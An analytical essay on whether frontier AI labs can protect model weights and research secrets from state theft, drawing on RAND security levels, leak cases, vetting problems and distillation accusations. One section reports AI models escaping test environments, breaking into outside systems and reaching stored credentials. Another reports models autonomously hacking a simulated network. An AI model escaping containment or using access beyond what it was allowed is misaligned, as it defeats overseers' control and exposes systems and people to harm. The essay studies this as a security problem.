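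Most of these people want more government involvement in AI security, and they rely heavily on private conversations. But insiders who have left a lab, or who speak anonymously, have less reason than the company to flatter it. Based on their views and the labs' policies, a reasonable guess is that the best-protected labs are now around SL3, with weaker protection against their own staff than RAND intended for that level, and that the rest are nearer SL2. Google might be an exception, because it has defended itself against Chinese state hackers since at least 2009. If the guess is right, the labs are one or two levels short of stopping routine state operations and two or three short of stopping a top-priority one.

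### Leaks and thefts

Outsiders have obtained unpublished weights at least twice. In February 2023 Meta began giving its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy.

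Both companies had given copies of their weights to outsiders, and in each case the leak came from one recipient who passed them on, not from a break-in. The leaks are therefore weak evidence of how well a lab can guard weights it hasn't shared. They do show the risk of letting other organisations hold copies. Labs that rent machines from cloud companies also take this risk, because they have to put copies of their weights on those machines, though the controls there are far stronger than on a researcher's laptop.

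Linwei Ding's theft from Google is closer to the kind that could undermine the race-to-lead argument. Ding, a software engineer at the company, began copying confidential material about its AI chips and supercomputers in May 2022. He copied it into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, taking more than a thousand files over about a year. Google discovered the uploads at the end of 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

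The Ding case shows that an ordinary employee, using very simple methods, could take technical secrets for a year from the lab with perhaps the best security. A professional spy would presumably have been more careful than Ding, who advertised the results to investors. But Ding took documents, not weights, and a method that works for PDFs would not work for terabytes of data. The case also doesn't prove that Chinese intelligence was behind the theft. To convict someone of economic espionage, American prosecutors have to show that the thief meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it.

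### When a lab's own models break in

According to OpenAI, in July 2026 some of its models got out of a test, broke into Hugging Face (the main website for sharing open-weight models), and reached stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Stored secrets are usually things like passwords and access keys, which let an attacker pose as a legitimate user. That is one of the main routes to weights on RAND's list.

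OpenAI was already running the models on its own equipment, which gave them a head start over a foreign hacker and makes the episode more like an insider attack than an outside one. Reaching secrets is also different from copying weights. Even so, the barriers around a test are supposed to contain models that try to get out, and these didn't. A lab with SL4's four independent layers of defence around its secrets would probably have stopped the models sooner.

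Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped from tests that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models got into real computer systems because somebody had misconfigured a contractor's test environment. Anthropic had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test. It blamed the incidents partly on the models' behaviour and partly on "a failure of operational security". The misconfiguration did not put any weights at risk, but a similar mistake on a system that holds weights could expose them to human attackers as well.

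Because of these episodes, weight security is now partly about stopping models from getting out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists it among the measures that block the company's own models from doing harm, alongside isolated test environments and reviews of the code the models write. Much of this work should also help against spies, since a limit on what leaves a server applies no matter who is sending the data. Such a limit doesn't address the risk of a bribed technician carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

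### How much silence proves

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. This is weaker evidence of good security than it seems, because RAND's experts believe that most of the top operations by states never come to light.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that some state has already stolen a frontier model's weights. The absence of any public report of such a theft should lower that estimate to about 26% if one in five thefts would have become public by now, or to about 8% if four in five would have. RAND's view is much closer to the first assumption.

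A lab that discovers a theft may also keep it quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and according to *The New York Times*, which first reported the breach in July 2024, it didn't tell the FBI either. The company believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. When Google revealed in January 2010 that hackers in China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property, it said at least twenty other large companies had been targets, but only a handful of them came forward.

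The gap between Chinese and American models is better evidence against theft than the lack of reported thefts. It makes a steady supply of stolen weights less likely, but it could exist even if someone had once stolen a model that is now out of date.

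## Whether state-proof security can be reached in time

If the best-protected labs are at about SL3, they need to move up two more levels before they could expect to stop China's best effort. People who have studied the problem disagree about whether a lab can ever reach that level. Most who think it's possible doubt that it will happen before AI automates AI research.

### How far apart the experts are

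The most optimistic experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study thought the measures for SL3 would be enough to stop every attacker, including a state's top-priority operation. Others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder such an operation. The experts mostly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5.

Part of the disagreement is about what states can do. The experts' estimates were fairly close for ordinary hacking, but varied widely for recruiting employees, tampering with equipment, entering buildings and picking up stray signals. Academics seldom study these methods, and few attackers use them. RAND noticed that even some senior security specialists hadn't heard of certain tools that states have, or assumed they couldn't work. This is a reason to give the most hopeful view less weight, since someone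 who has never come across an attack will tend to think a lab is safe from it.

The SL5 Task Force's optimism is more qualified. Thiergart and colleagues want American labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. They don't expect labs to work under the full rules before then. A lab would prepare the parts that take years and leave the rest until it has a model that justifies it. But 2028 or 2029 is a target, and the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, thinks that on the default path SL5 will probably come after automated AI research.

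Nevo, who led the RAND study, wrote in 2025 that if American security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from rival states, the country would still be "years away" from managing it. He proposed a national sprint of two to three years, run from the White House, to develop the missing hardware, software, vetting methods and buildings. The full-scale data centres alone would cost tens of billions of dollars. Like the Task Force, he wants the country to have SL5 available without having to use it yet, and he says this would not in itself slow AI progress. He doubts that companies would pay for this, because they bear only part of the harm from a break-in. For example, a company's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer if a foreign state hid a flaw in its model to exploit in a future war.

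RAND's verdict in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and would probably take help from the national security community, is less bleak than it sounds. RAND deliberately left out measures that depend on new research or that might turn out to be infeasible, so most of what is missing is engineering. The engineering has been slow, though. Two years after RAND recommended a sealed device for running models, *AI Security Priorities*, which ranks the field's needs using the views of more than 20 experts, still listed one as something to design and build. (Some of its contributors own shares in AI security companies that could profit from its recommendations.)

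Situational Awareness cites a more pessimistic security expert, unnamed, who told Aschenbrenner that even after an all-out private effort, China would probably still get the weights of an AGI if that were its first priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the risk below 10%. Aschenbrenner doesn't say what period this estimate covers, which matters because a 9% risk per year adds up to 38% over five years.

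A researcher at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, thinks the labs are at least several years from even a pared-down SL5, and that models worth protecting at that level will probably arrive first. One reason is that RAND's SL5 requires a lab to write its own software or get it from an extremely reliable source, but researchers at a frontier lab use a very long list of outside programs, some of which hobbyists maintain in their spare time. Replacing them would take many new engineers, any of whom could plant a flaw. A private replacement would also have far fewer users than a popular public program, so its accidental flaws would take longer to find.

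The most pessimistic people think labs wouldn't adopt the necessary measures even if those measures would work. The commenter from formal security who doubted that anyone could protect a file in daily use for two years had often told organisations what it would take to get the assurance they wanted. The organisations usually refused, then adopted something much weaker and called it equivalent.

This pessimism is more plausible over two years than over a shorter period. Suppose a lab has only a 50% chance of keeping its weights secure for two years, and the risk is the same every month. Its chance of losing them in any given six months is then about 16%. If superintelligence is as decisive as supporters of racing believe, and arrives within months of automated research, the lab may need to protect its weights for only six months. However, the risk wouldn't be constant, because China would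 try hardest to steal the weights during those months.

### The labs' own dates

Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a lab that is close to automating its research, so the labs' forecasts for reaching that point matter more than forecasts for AGI. In their March 2026 draft, they noted that OpenAI expected automated researchers by 2028 and quoted Amodei, who thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself. Anthropic's security roadmap allows for something close to this as early as the start of 2027.

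If the option of SL5 becomes available between the start of 2028 and the end of 2029, a lab that decides to use it on the first day and takes six months to switch it on would have SL5 between the middle of 2028 and the middle of 2030. The table compares these dates with three dates for automated research.

| AI research becomes automated | SL5 working in mid-2028 | SL5 working in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
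| Start of 2027 | 18 months late | 42 months late |
| Start of 2028 | 6 months late | 30 months late |
| Start of 2029 | 6 months early | 18 months late |

Security arrives first in only one of six cases, the one in which the Task Force meets its earliest date and the labs miss theirs by a year or two. If the risk of theft in the meantime were 5% a month, the chance of losing the weights would be 26% over a 6-month delay and 60% over an 18-month delay.

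The labs' dates may well be too early. Companies that raise money on the promise of automated research have an incentive to expect it soon, and similar forecasts have slipped before. But data centres and new chips are often late too. Whether SL5 arrives in time probably depends as much on the pace of AI progress as on the pace of security work. This is awkward for supporters of racing, because the sooner they expect AGI, the more urgent racing seems and the less reason they have to think anyone will be able to protect it.

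The six months also provide less margin than they appear to. They are about twice the latest measured public lead, and they start only when somebody decides to start them. A lab may not recognise that its research has become automated until some time later, because people will hand over the work gradually. A lab in a close race with other American companies would also be tempted to wait for one more sign.

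### What has to start years ahead

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a coordinated effort could improve some aspects of security fairly soon, but securing facilities and the hardware supply would probably take years. A lab can cut the number of people with access to the weights within weeks if its managers accept that this will frustrate researchers, but getting a new kind of chip takes longer.

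Chips are the clearest case, because the protections SL5 needs have to be in the design before the manufacturer sends it to the factory. A lab that finds a protection missing from a finished chip has to wait for a later generation. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want labs to negotiate with chip companies while the chips are still being designed, and they warn that a lab can't make up for a late start. A protection requested now would probably not appear in working chips before 2028. The lab would then have to buy enough of those chips to train and run its best models, while its data centres were still full of older ones.

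Buildings have a similar problem, because engineers have to plan the radio shielding, separate power supply and continuous walls before construction. Thiergart and colleagues don't think a lab can add such features at short notice. Labs keep committing to new data centres, and any built without these features probably won't reach SL5. Nevo proposes starting with a feasibility study, which would include a search for existing buildings worth converting, then building small pilot sites, and only after that full-scale data centres. Two to three years seems tight for all of this.

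Vetting staff also takes time. AI Frontiers reports that a standard American government background check can take months or even years. The draft standard uses private checks instead, repeated every 13 months for people in the most sensitive jobs. A lab that began vetting only when it already needed SL5 would have to either leave much of its staff idle or let unvetted people in under extra supervision.

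Habits may take longest to change. The Apollo researcher expects that if a security team introduced a finished SL5 system all at once, people who couldn't get their work done would soon overwhelm the team with requests for exceptions. People in the AI industry also often gossip about confidential work, which secure hardware and physical barriers can't prevent.

RAND normally advises finishing one security level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. It makes an exception for organisations that must move up several levels within a few years, advising them to start on the slowest parts of the higher levels while still completing the lower ones. This exception applies to a lab that believes its own forecasts of near-term AGI.

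### What security costs the research

RAND's experts disagreed most about the security measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They also argued heatedly about limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. One side thought such limits would be very effective and barely noticeable, and the other thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate work. Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown is therefore a guess about an effect on which specialists disagree widely.

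The Apollo researcher thinks most people in AI badly underestimate how much such security would slow research. Researchers would have to wait for approval to run an experiment or use a new tool, and sometimes for a workspace to be unlocked after a false alarm. They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and see fewer results from other teams. They might not be able to use the newest models freely as assistants, which would matter more as the models became better researchers than they are. Few of these delays would be long, but research depends on trying something, seeing what happens and trying again, so a day's wait at each step adds up.

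Tight security might hurt safety research more than other AI research. Much of safety research involves experiments on the strongest model available, such as training it in different ways, looking for holes in the systems that monitor it, or checking whether a weaker model can supervise it. Many people need broad access to that model to do this work, but it is also the model a lab most wants to lock away. Researchers improving training methods can do more of their work on small models that aren't worth stealing.

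A rough calculation suggests security may still be worth the slowdown. Suppose a country has a 12-month lead and wants to use it for safety research, and that perfect security slows this research by a third. The country gets eight months' worth of work done. Without security, it gets 12 months' worth if nobody steals the model, but only two if an early theft cuts the lead to two months. Security is then the better choice if the risk of theft without it is above 40%. Aschenbrenner's expert would put the risk well above that for an AGI, and so would many people who want a race.

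Nevo replies that only the small groups who need to read the full weights would work under the strictest rules, though he accepts that most of them would be unhappy about the isolation. This answers the fear that every engineer at OpenAI would have to work in a windowless room, at least if the aim is only to protect weights. It doesn't fully answer the Apollo researcher, who complains that people would wait longer and see less even if they could stay at their own desks.

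Staff could also leave. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, warned that engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Thiergart and colleagues avoid the worst of this by allowing secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, connected to distant data centres. Staff in those offices would still have to work without phones or windows, though, and a nearby competitor may not impose those restrictions.

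### Researchers from China

Vetting is harder for AI than for most secret work because so many of the best researchers come from China, the country the labs are trying to keep out. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly 50% of top-tier research talent is originally from China, and says it might be impossible to vet a large fraction of the people a secret project would want. The estimate comes from the think tank MacroPolo, which based origin on where researchers took their first degree and counted researchers worldwide, including those who work in China and plan to stay. Among top-tier researchers at American institutions, MacroPolo found that about 38% were from China in 2022, roughly the same share as from the United States.

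A lab would be negligent to ignore the security risks of hiring people who have lived in China. Investigators can't easily interview an applicant's old neighbours in Chengdu or trust the records they get from there. Chinese intelligence can also put pressure on relatives who still live in China, so an employee might spy without wanting to.

Excluding everyone born in China would be a poor answer, however. The labs would lose much of their talent, and some of the people excluded would take what they know to Chinese companies. The United States has made this mistake before. In 1950 it suspected Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. It let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead the Chinese missile programme.

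Birthplace is also a weak guide to who will spy. Aldrich Ames, an American-born CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests in that time. The draft standard instead relies on limiting what any one person can do and on monitoring people more closely the more access they have. People in the middle grades would have to report foreign contacts, and those in the top grade would accept restrictions on where they could work after leaving.

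American employment law may limit how far a private company can take these measures. Nevo suggests that Congress might need to make exceptions, and he cites as a precedent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's special rules for screening people who work at reactors. Thiergart and colleagues mention classified contracts, information sharing with the government and new laws as possible ways to get better checks. All of these would also take time, and new laws would need Congress to cooperate.

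### Would a government do better?

Aschenbrenner admits that the government has an imperfect record on security, but he thinks nobody else has the necessary authority or experience. The government can vet people far more intrusively than a company can, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes breaking into foreign networks. Nevo would have the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every three months, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. No commercial tester could fully imitate a hostile state. Nevo would also have the government own the most secure data centres and run them with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories.

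A single government project would also give China one target instead of three or more. In the earlier example, all three labs keep their weights secure only 61% of the time, while one project with the same protection does so 85% of the time. This advantage disappears if the other labs keep working outside the project and stay close behind it.

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for such an effort, and its security record is discouraging. According to AI Frontiers, it employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked all of them. Scientists at Los Alamos lived behind fences and couldn't discuss their work at dinner. Soviet intelligence still had at least three sources there: Klaus Fuchs, the young physicist Theodore Hall and a machinist, David Greenglass. Fuchs had arrived with the British delegation, and the Americans had accepted Britain's assurance that he was safe.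 An American AI project would likewise depend on vetting by its chip suppliers, builders and allies.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project mostly fall between one and three years. In 1951 the congressional committee on atomic energy put it at 18 months or more. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that without intelligence about the American bomb, the Soviet Union could have built its own by 1951 or 1952 rather than 1949. He also thought the shortage of uranium did a lot to set the pace of the Soviet project, and spies could not relieve that shortage. So the United States kept a four-year lead even though spies had thoroughly penetrated its project, and better security might have extended the lead to six or seven years. This could lend some support to export controls, since a shortage of chips may slow a rival's AI project as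 the shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet one. But stolen weights are a finished product, whereas the Soviets still had to build a bomb from what they stole.

Secrecy may have worked better against Germany. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a nuclear reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard begged him not to publish, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe made the same kind of measurement in Heidelberg, got it wrong and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. The Germans turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner thinks that Fermi's silence kept them from noticing the mistake, and that this doomed their project.

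Fermi's silence may have helped, but it probably did not decide the outcome. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle worked out in 1941 that impurities in the graphite had probably spoiled Bothe's result. German army officials seem to have decided that making pure enough graphite would cost too much when they could get heavy water from occupied Norway. The German project also had far less money and staff than the American one.

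The graphite story supports keeping research methods secret more than it supports the hope of protecting weights. Withholding a result can help if the rival happens to make a mistake, and it helps even if other results leak. But a single successful theft of a model's weight file gives the rival everything in it.

The American government's more recent record is mixed. Hackers stole the personnel and clearance records of about 22 million people from it, and RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. After Edward Snowden took a huge number of documents from the NSA, the agency began requiring two authorised people for sensitive decisions and monitoring its own staff for unusual behaviour. Anne Neuberger, who became its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that trusted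 insiders could be a real threat. An AI project would benefit from what the NSA learned and might avoid a similar breach. This record makes it plausible that a government project would be clearly more secure than a private one, but it gives little support for a single-digit figure.

### AI as burglar and locksmith

Most of these judgements date from before AI became good at hacking. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network. In April, a model had become the first to beat an easier network with weak defences. The new network, Zero Energy, had stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

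Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. RAND allowed its weakest class of attacker up to $1,000. But OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off during the test, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. A lab at SL3 or above would have people and software looking for intruders, and might well have caught the models.

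AI attackers still have limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the security company Irregular had the model look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17% or less at each level. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the ratings may not match what is difficult for a model. The elite challenges are probably closest to the work that distinguishes top state operations, though nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say for sure.

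For now, AI probably helps weak attackers more than it helps China's best hackers, though China could use it to try many more routes of attack at once. It may not need an American model for that. If Chinese open-weight models stay six to seven months behind at hacking, China should have a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra by the middle of 2027, and it could remove any safeguards.

Defenders are gaining too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how Claude, working with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The method, formal verification, uses mathematics to show that a program can't misbehave in a specified way, whereas testing only shows that it didn't misbehave on the inputs somebody tried. Such proofs used to take experts years, so hardly anyone attempted them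 outside a few critical systems. Claude's proofs cover the compiled code that the machine runs, so they also catch faults introduced when the programmer's text is translated into that code. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

This weakens one of the Apollo researcher's objections. A lab's home-made tools may have few users to find their flaws, but AI could now examine them line by line and prove that some kinds of flaw are absent. AI could also write many of the replacements, so the lab would need fewer new engineers. The lab has a head start, because it can use its newest model to look for flaws in its own software months before an attacker has an equally good model. Nevo worries that defenders will waste this kind of advantage, since they have to evaluate, approve and install each fix, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. He notes that a leading lab's software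 can run to billions of lines.

A program can also be unsafe despite a flawless proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof covers only a particular mathematical model of the program and a particular statement of what the program should do. The model may leave something out, or the statement may be wrong. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that people still need experts, but the point is a standard one. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, they expect the hard part to be deciding what to prove. Even a simple requirement such as "no outsider can read the weights" is very hard to state formally for a lab's system of thousands of chips.

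Better software would block only some of the routes to the weights. In the earlier illustration of nine equally promising routes, completely blocking the four that involve ordinary hacking would cut the attacker's chance of success only from 61% to 41%, because the attacker could still bribe a technician, tamper with a shipment or physically enter the building. AI also does little to speed up the slowest preparations. It may help design a secure chip or search a job applicant's records, but a factory still has to make the chip, and workers still have to construct the buildings.

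## Ways a lead leaks without theft of weights

Even if American labs made their weights impossible to steal, Chinese labs could still learn the methods behind American models, train on the models' answers, or work out the same methods independently. Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips and no publicly known theft of weights, so at least one of these routes probably works well already.

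### What algorithmic secrets are worth

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimated that American algorithmic secrets could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power to China. He assumed that better algorithms cut the computing power a model needs by about two-thirds each year, so an advantage that large would require American labs to be about two to four years ahead. He thought export controls raised China's computing costs perhaps threefold and cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars, and he complained that the labs were leaking methods that could offset that increase.

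Aschenbrenner wanted labs to protect their secret methods years before the weights, because nobody can steal an AGI's weights until somebody has trained one. But in 2024 the labs were running short of text to train on, and he thought they were already inventing ways around this, such as letting models learn by trial and error or write their own training material. He predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China by the middle of 2026.

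If the computing power used for frontier training grows fivefold a year and better algorithms triple what a given amount of it can do, then effective computing power, which counts both, grows fifteenfold a year. The table uses that rate to convert his multiples into the months the frontier takes to gain each advantage.

| Advantage in effective computing power | Months of frontier progress |
|---|---|
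| 2 times | 3 |
| 3 times | 5 |
| 10 times | 10 |
| 100 times | 20 |

By this conversion, a public lead of three to ten months equals a two- to tenfold advantage in effective computing power, including America's advantage in chips. So American secrets can't be giving American labs close to a hundredfold advantage today, unless Chinese labs make up nearly all of it by other means.

### Can a lab keep a secret?

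Aschenbrenner thinks labs could keep these secrets. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important ones in 2024, but probably only dozens at each lab needed the details of how to make a particular breakthrough work. A lab could vet those people, limit their access to one another's work and watch them closely. He also cites people at trading firms such as Jane Street, who told him they could ruin their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms keep their secrets.

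The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people know a method. If each of them has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, a method known to 1,000 people has a 63% chance of leaking that year, and one known to 50 people has a 5% chance.

Trading firms are a less comforting example than they seem. They often bar departing staff from working for a competitor for a year or more, which California, where most frontier labs are based, doesn't allow. And two months before Aschenbrenner published his essays, Jane Street sued a rival, Millennium, alleging that two traders had taken a valuable strategy with them when they left. (The firms later settled.)

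Brass-Gershovich and colleagues looked at the problem in more detail, with help from 20 experts in security and AI. They found that a secret's value has little to do with how easy it is to guard. The idea behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A complicated training system is harder to steal, but more engineers need to know about it. The same recipe may exist as code on several laptops, in a document and in its inventors' memories, and a lab has to protect every copy. Someone who leaves can also tell a new employer which experiments failed, which may save as much time as knowing what worked.

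The researchers listed 44 ways to get at secrets, including six that RAND had not needed in its study of weights, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing a researcher out in conversation. Experts worried most about people giving secrets away by talking, often without realising it. They also thought even amateurs could use several of the methods, because those methods rely more on mistakes like exposed passwords than on the attacker's skill.

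RAND's five security levels for insights are based on the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. A lab first has to protect its weights to a suitable level, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, and then add measures to protect the insights themselves.

| Level | Main additions for protecting secrets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion detection and private copies of AI models for internal tests |
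| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, encrypting laptops, and formal exit procedures for staff who leave |
| 3 | Named compartments with lists of who may enter, labelled documents, no personal devices for research, and monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, air-gapped networks, reporting of personal relationships, strict rules on foreign travel, and no coding assistants that run on outside servers |
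| 5 | Nobody working in more than one top compartment, no remote work, vetting to government standards, and living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs could start on the first three levels now. The top two would change how a lab works even more than the top two levels for protecting weights would, because the rules would cover conversations and travel as well as servers. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, which separate compartments prevent. The experts also disagreed about soundproof rooms and radio shielding. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential.

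Level 5 security seems worthwhile only for ideas that rivals would not soon discover on their own. Some ideas give a lab an advantage for years, others for only weeks. A lab may not know in advance which kind it has, but it would be foolish to house its researchers behind a fence to protect an idea that every competitor will have within months.

### The accusation against six companies

Distillation is the route with the most public evidence. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of it in a joint advisory. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, they have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. American labs don't allow this,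 so the companies allegedly spread their requests across direct access, cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries, and bought subscriptions in bulk to share among teams of developers.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. According to the website of the radio station WDEZ, Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 alone to Alibaba. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies.

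The agencies go further than the labs by calling distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because a company may put a lot of effort into something that saves it money without depending on it.

Some of the details in the advisory are also hard to believe. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the public couldn't use GPT-5 until that August or Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but in that case the agencies have the dates wrong.

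They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. White House officials made a similar claim in July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. Xian's point is good unless Moonshot had access to Fable before the public did or used its answers only for last-minute training.

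Beijing rejected the advisory the next day. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, but also described distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, adds that the agencies gave no evidence. These replies don't fit together very well, because calling distillation a common practice falls short of denying it.

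The ministry is right that American companies learn from Chinese models. The American lab Thinking Machines used material generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because Moonshot publishes its weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their models' answers. The difference matters less for the lead than for judging who has behaved badly, since a model learns just as much from answers obtained against the rules.

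### What a model's answers can teach

Distillation takes little data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's R1 was distilled into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. So a follower can copy much of a particular skill with little data, though much less of it carries over to very small models. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, and may do better on familiar tests than in ordinary use.

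By this standard, the Chinese companies had plenty of data. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax got 150 to 400 billion tokens from the exchanges Anthropic counted in February. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, one of Lambert's own open models, was about 20 billion tokens. But DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of those exchanges, which Lambert thought would make a negligible difference to its next model.

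A leading model's answers are most useful to a follower early in training, when the follower's model learns by imitating worked examples. They help even more if they include the leading model's reasoning, which is why American labs hide it. The labs don't always succeed. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move hidden reasoning from one model to another. After the imitation stage, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model has to make these attempts itself. Another model's answers can get it started in a new subject, but the follower still has to write the problems, build a reliable way of checking solutions and pay for the computing.

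Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time because reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that a smaller one sometimes works better for reasons nobody fully understands. Losing access to the newest Claude might therefore set a Chinese lab back less than it seems.

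DeepSeek has also shown that a lab can train a model to reason without copying another model's reasoning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone. That version was less efficient and a little odd, but it learned to reason. The researcher thinks Chinese labs could also hire experts to write out solutions, as American labs do, and that they distill mainly because it is cheaper and easier. Zyphra distills models too, so the researcher may be inclined to see the practice as harmless, but the point about R1 doesn't depend on that view.

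A thief who takes the weights gets a complete copy without any of this work. Distillation gives no direct access to the architecture, the training methods or the results of failed experiments.

### How much of the gap distillation closes

Epoch AI thinks distillation is the best explanation for how labs with less computing power keep up. It tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. If the reduction is threefold, the earlier table suggests that distillation shortens the lead by about five months. Ending it completely would then lengthen a public lead of three to ten months to between eight and fifteen months.

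This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's evidence comes from a few models and tests. But it suggests that the agencies and their critics disagree less than they appear to. Distillation could be worth more than the lowest measurement of the lead even if it isn't the core of what Chinese labs do. Lambert, who rejects the stronger claim that it is the core, still argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that stopping Chinese labs from using tricks to extract extra information from American models is important for the American lead.

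The five months would also be a one-time gain. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback if American labs blocked distillation. Small independent companies would suffer most, and large ones like ByteDance would suffer less because they have plenty of their own data. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, expects more lasting harm, arguing that the distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That seems likely only for labs that have neglected their own reinforcement learning, which the leading Chinese labs have not done.

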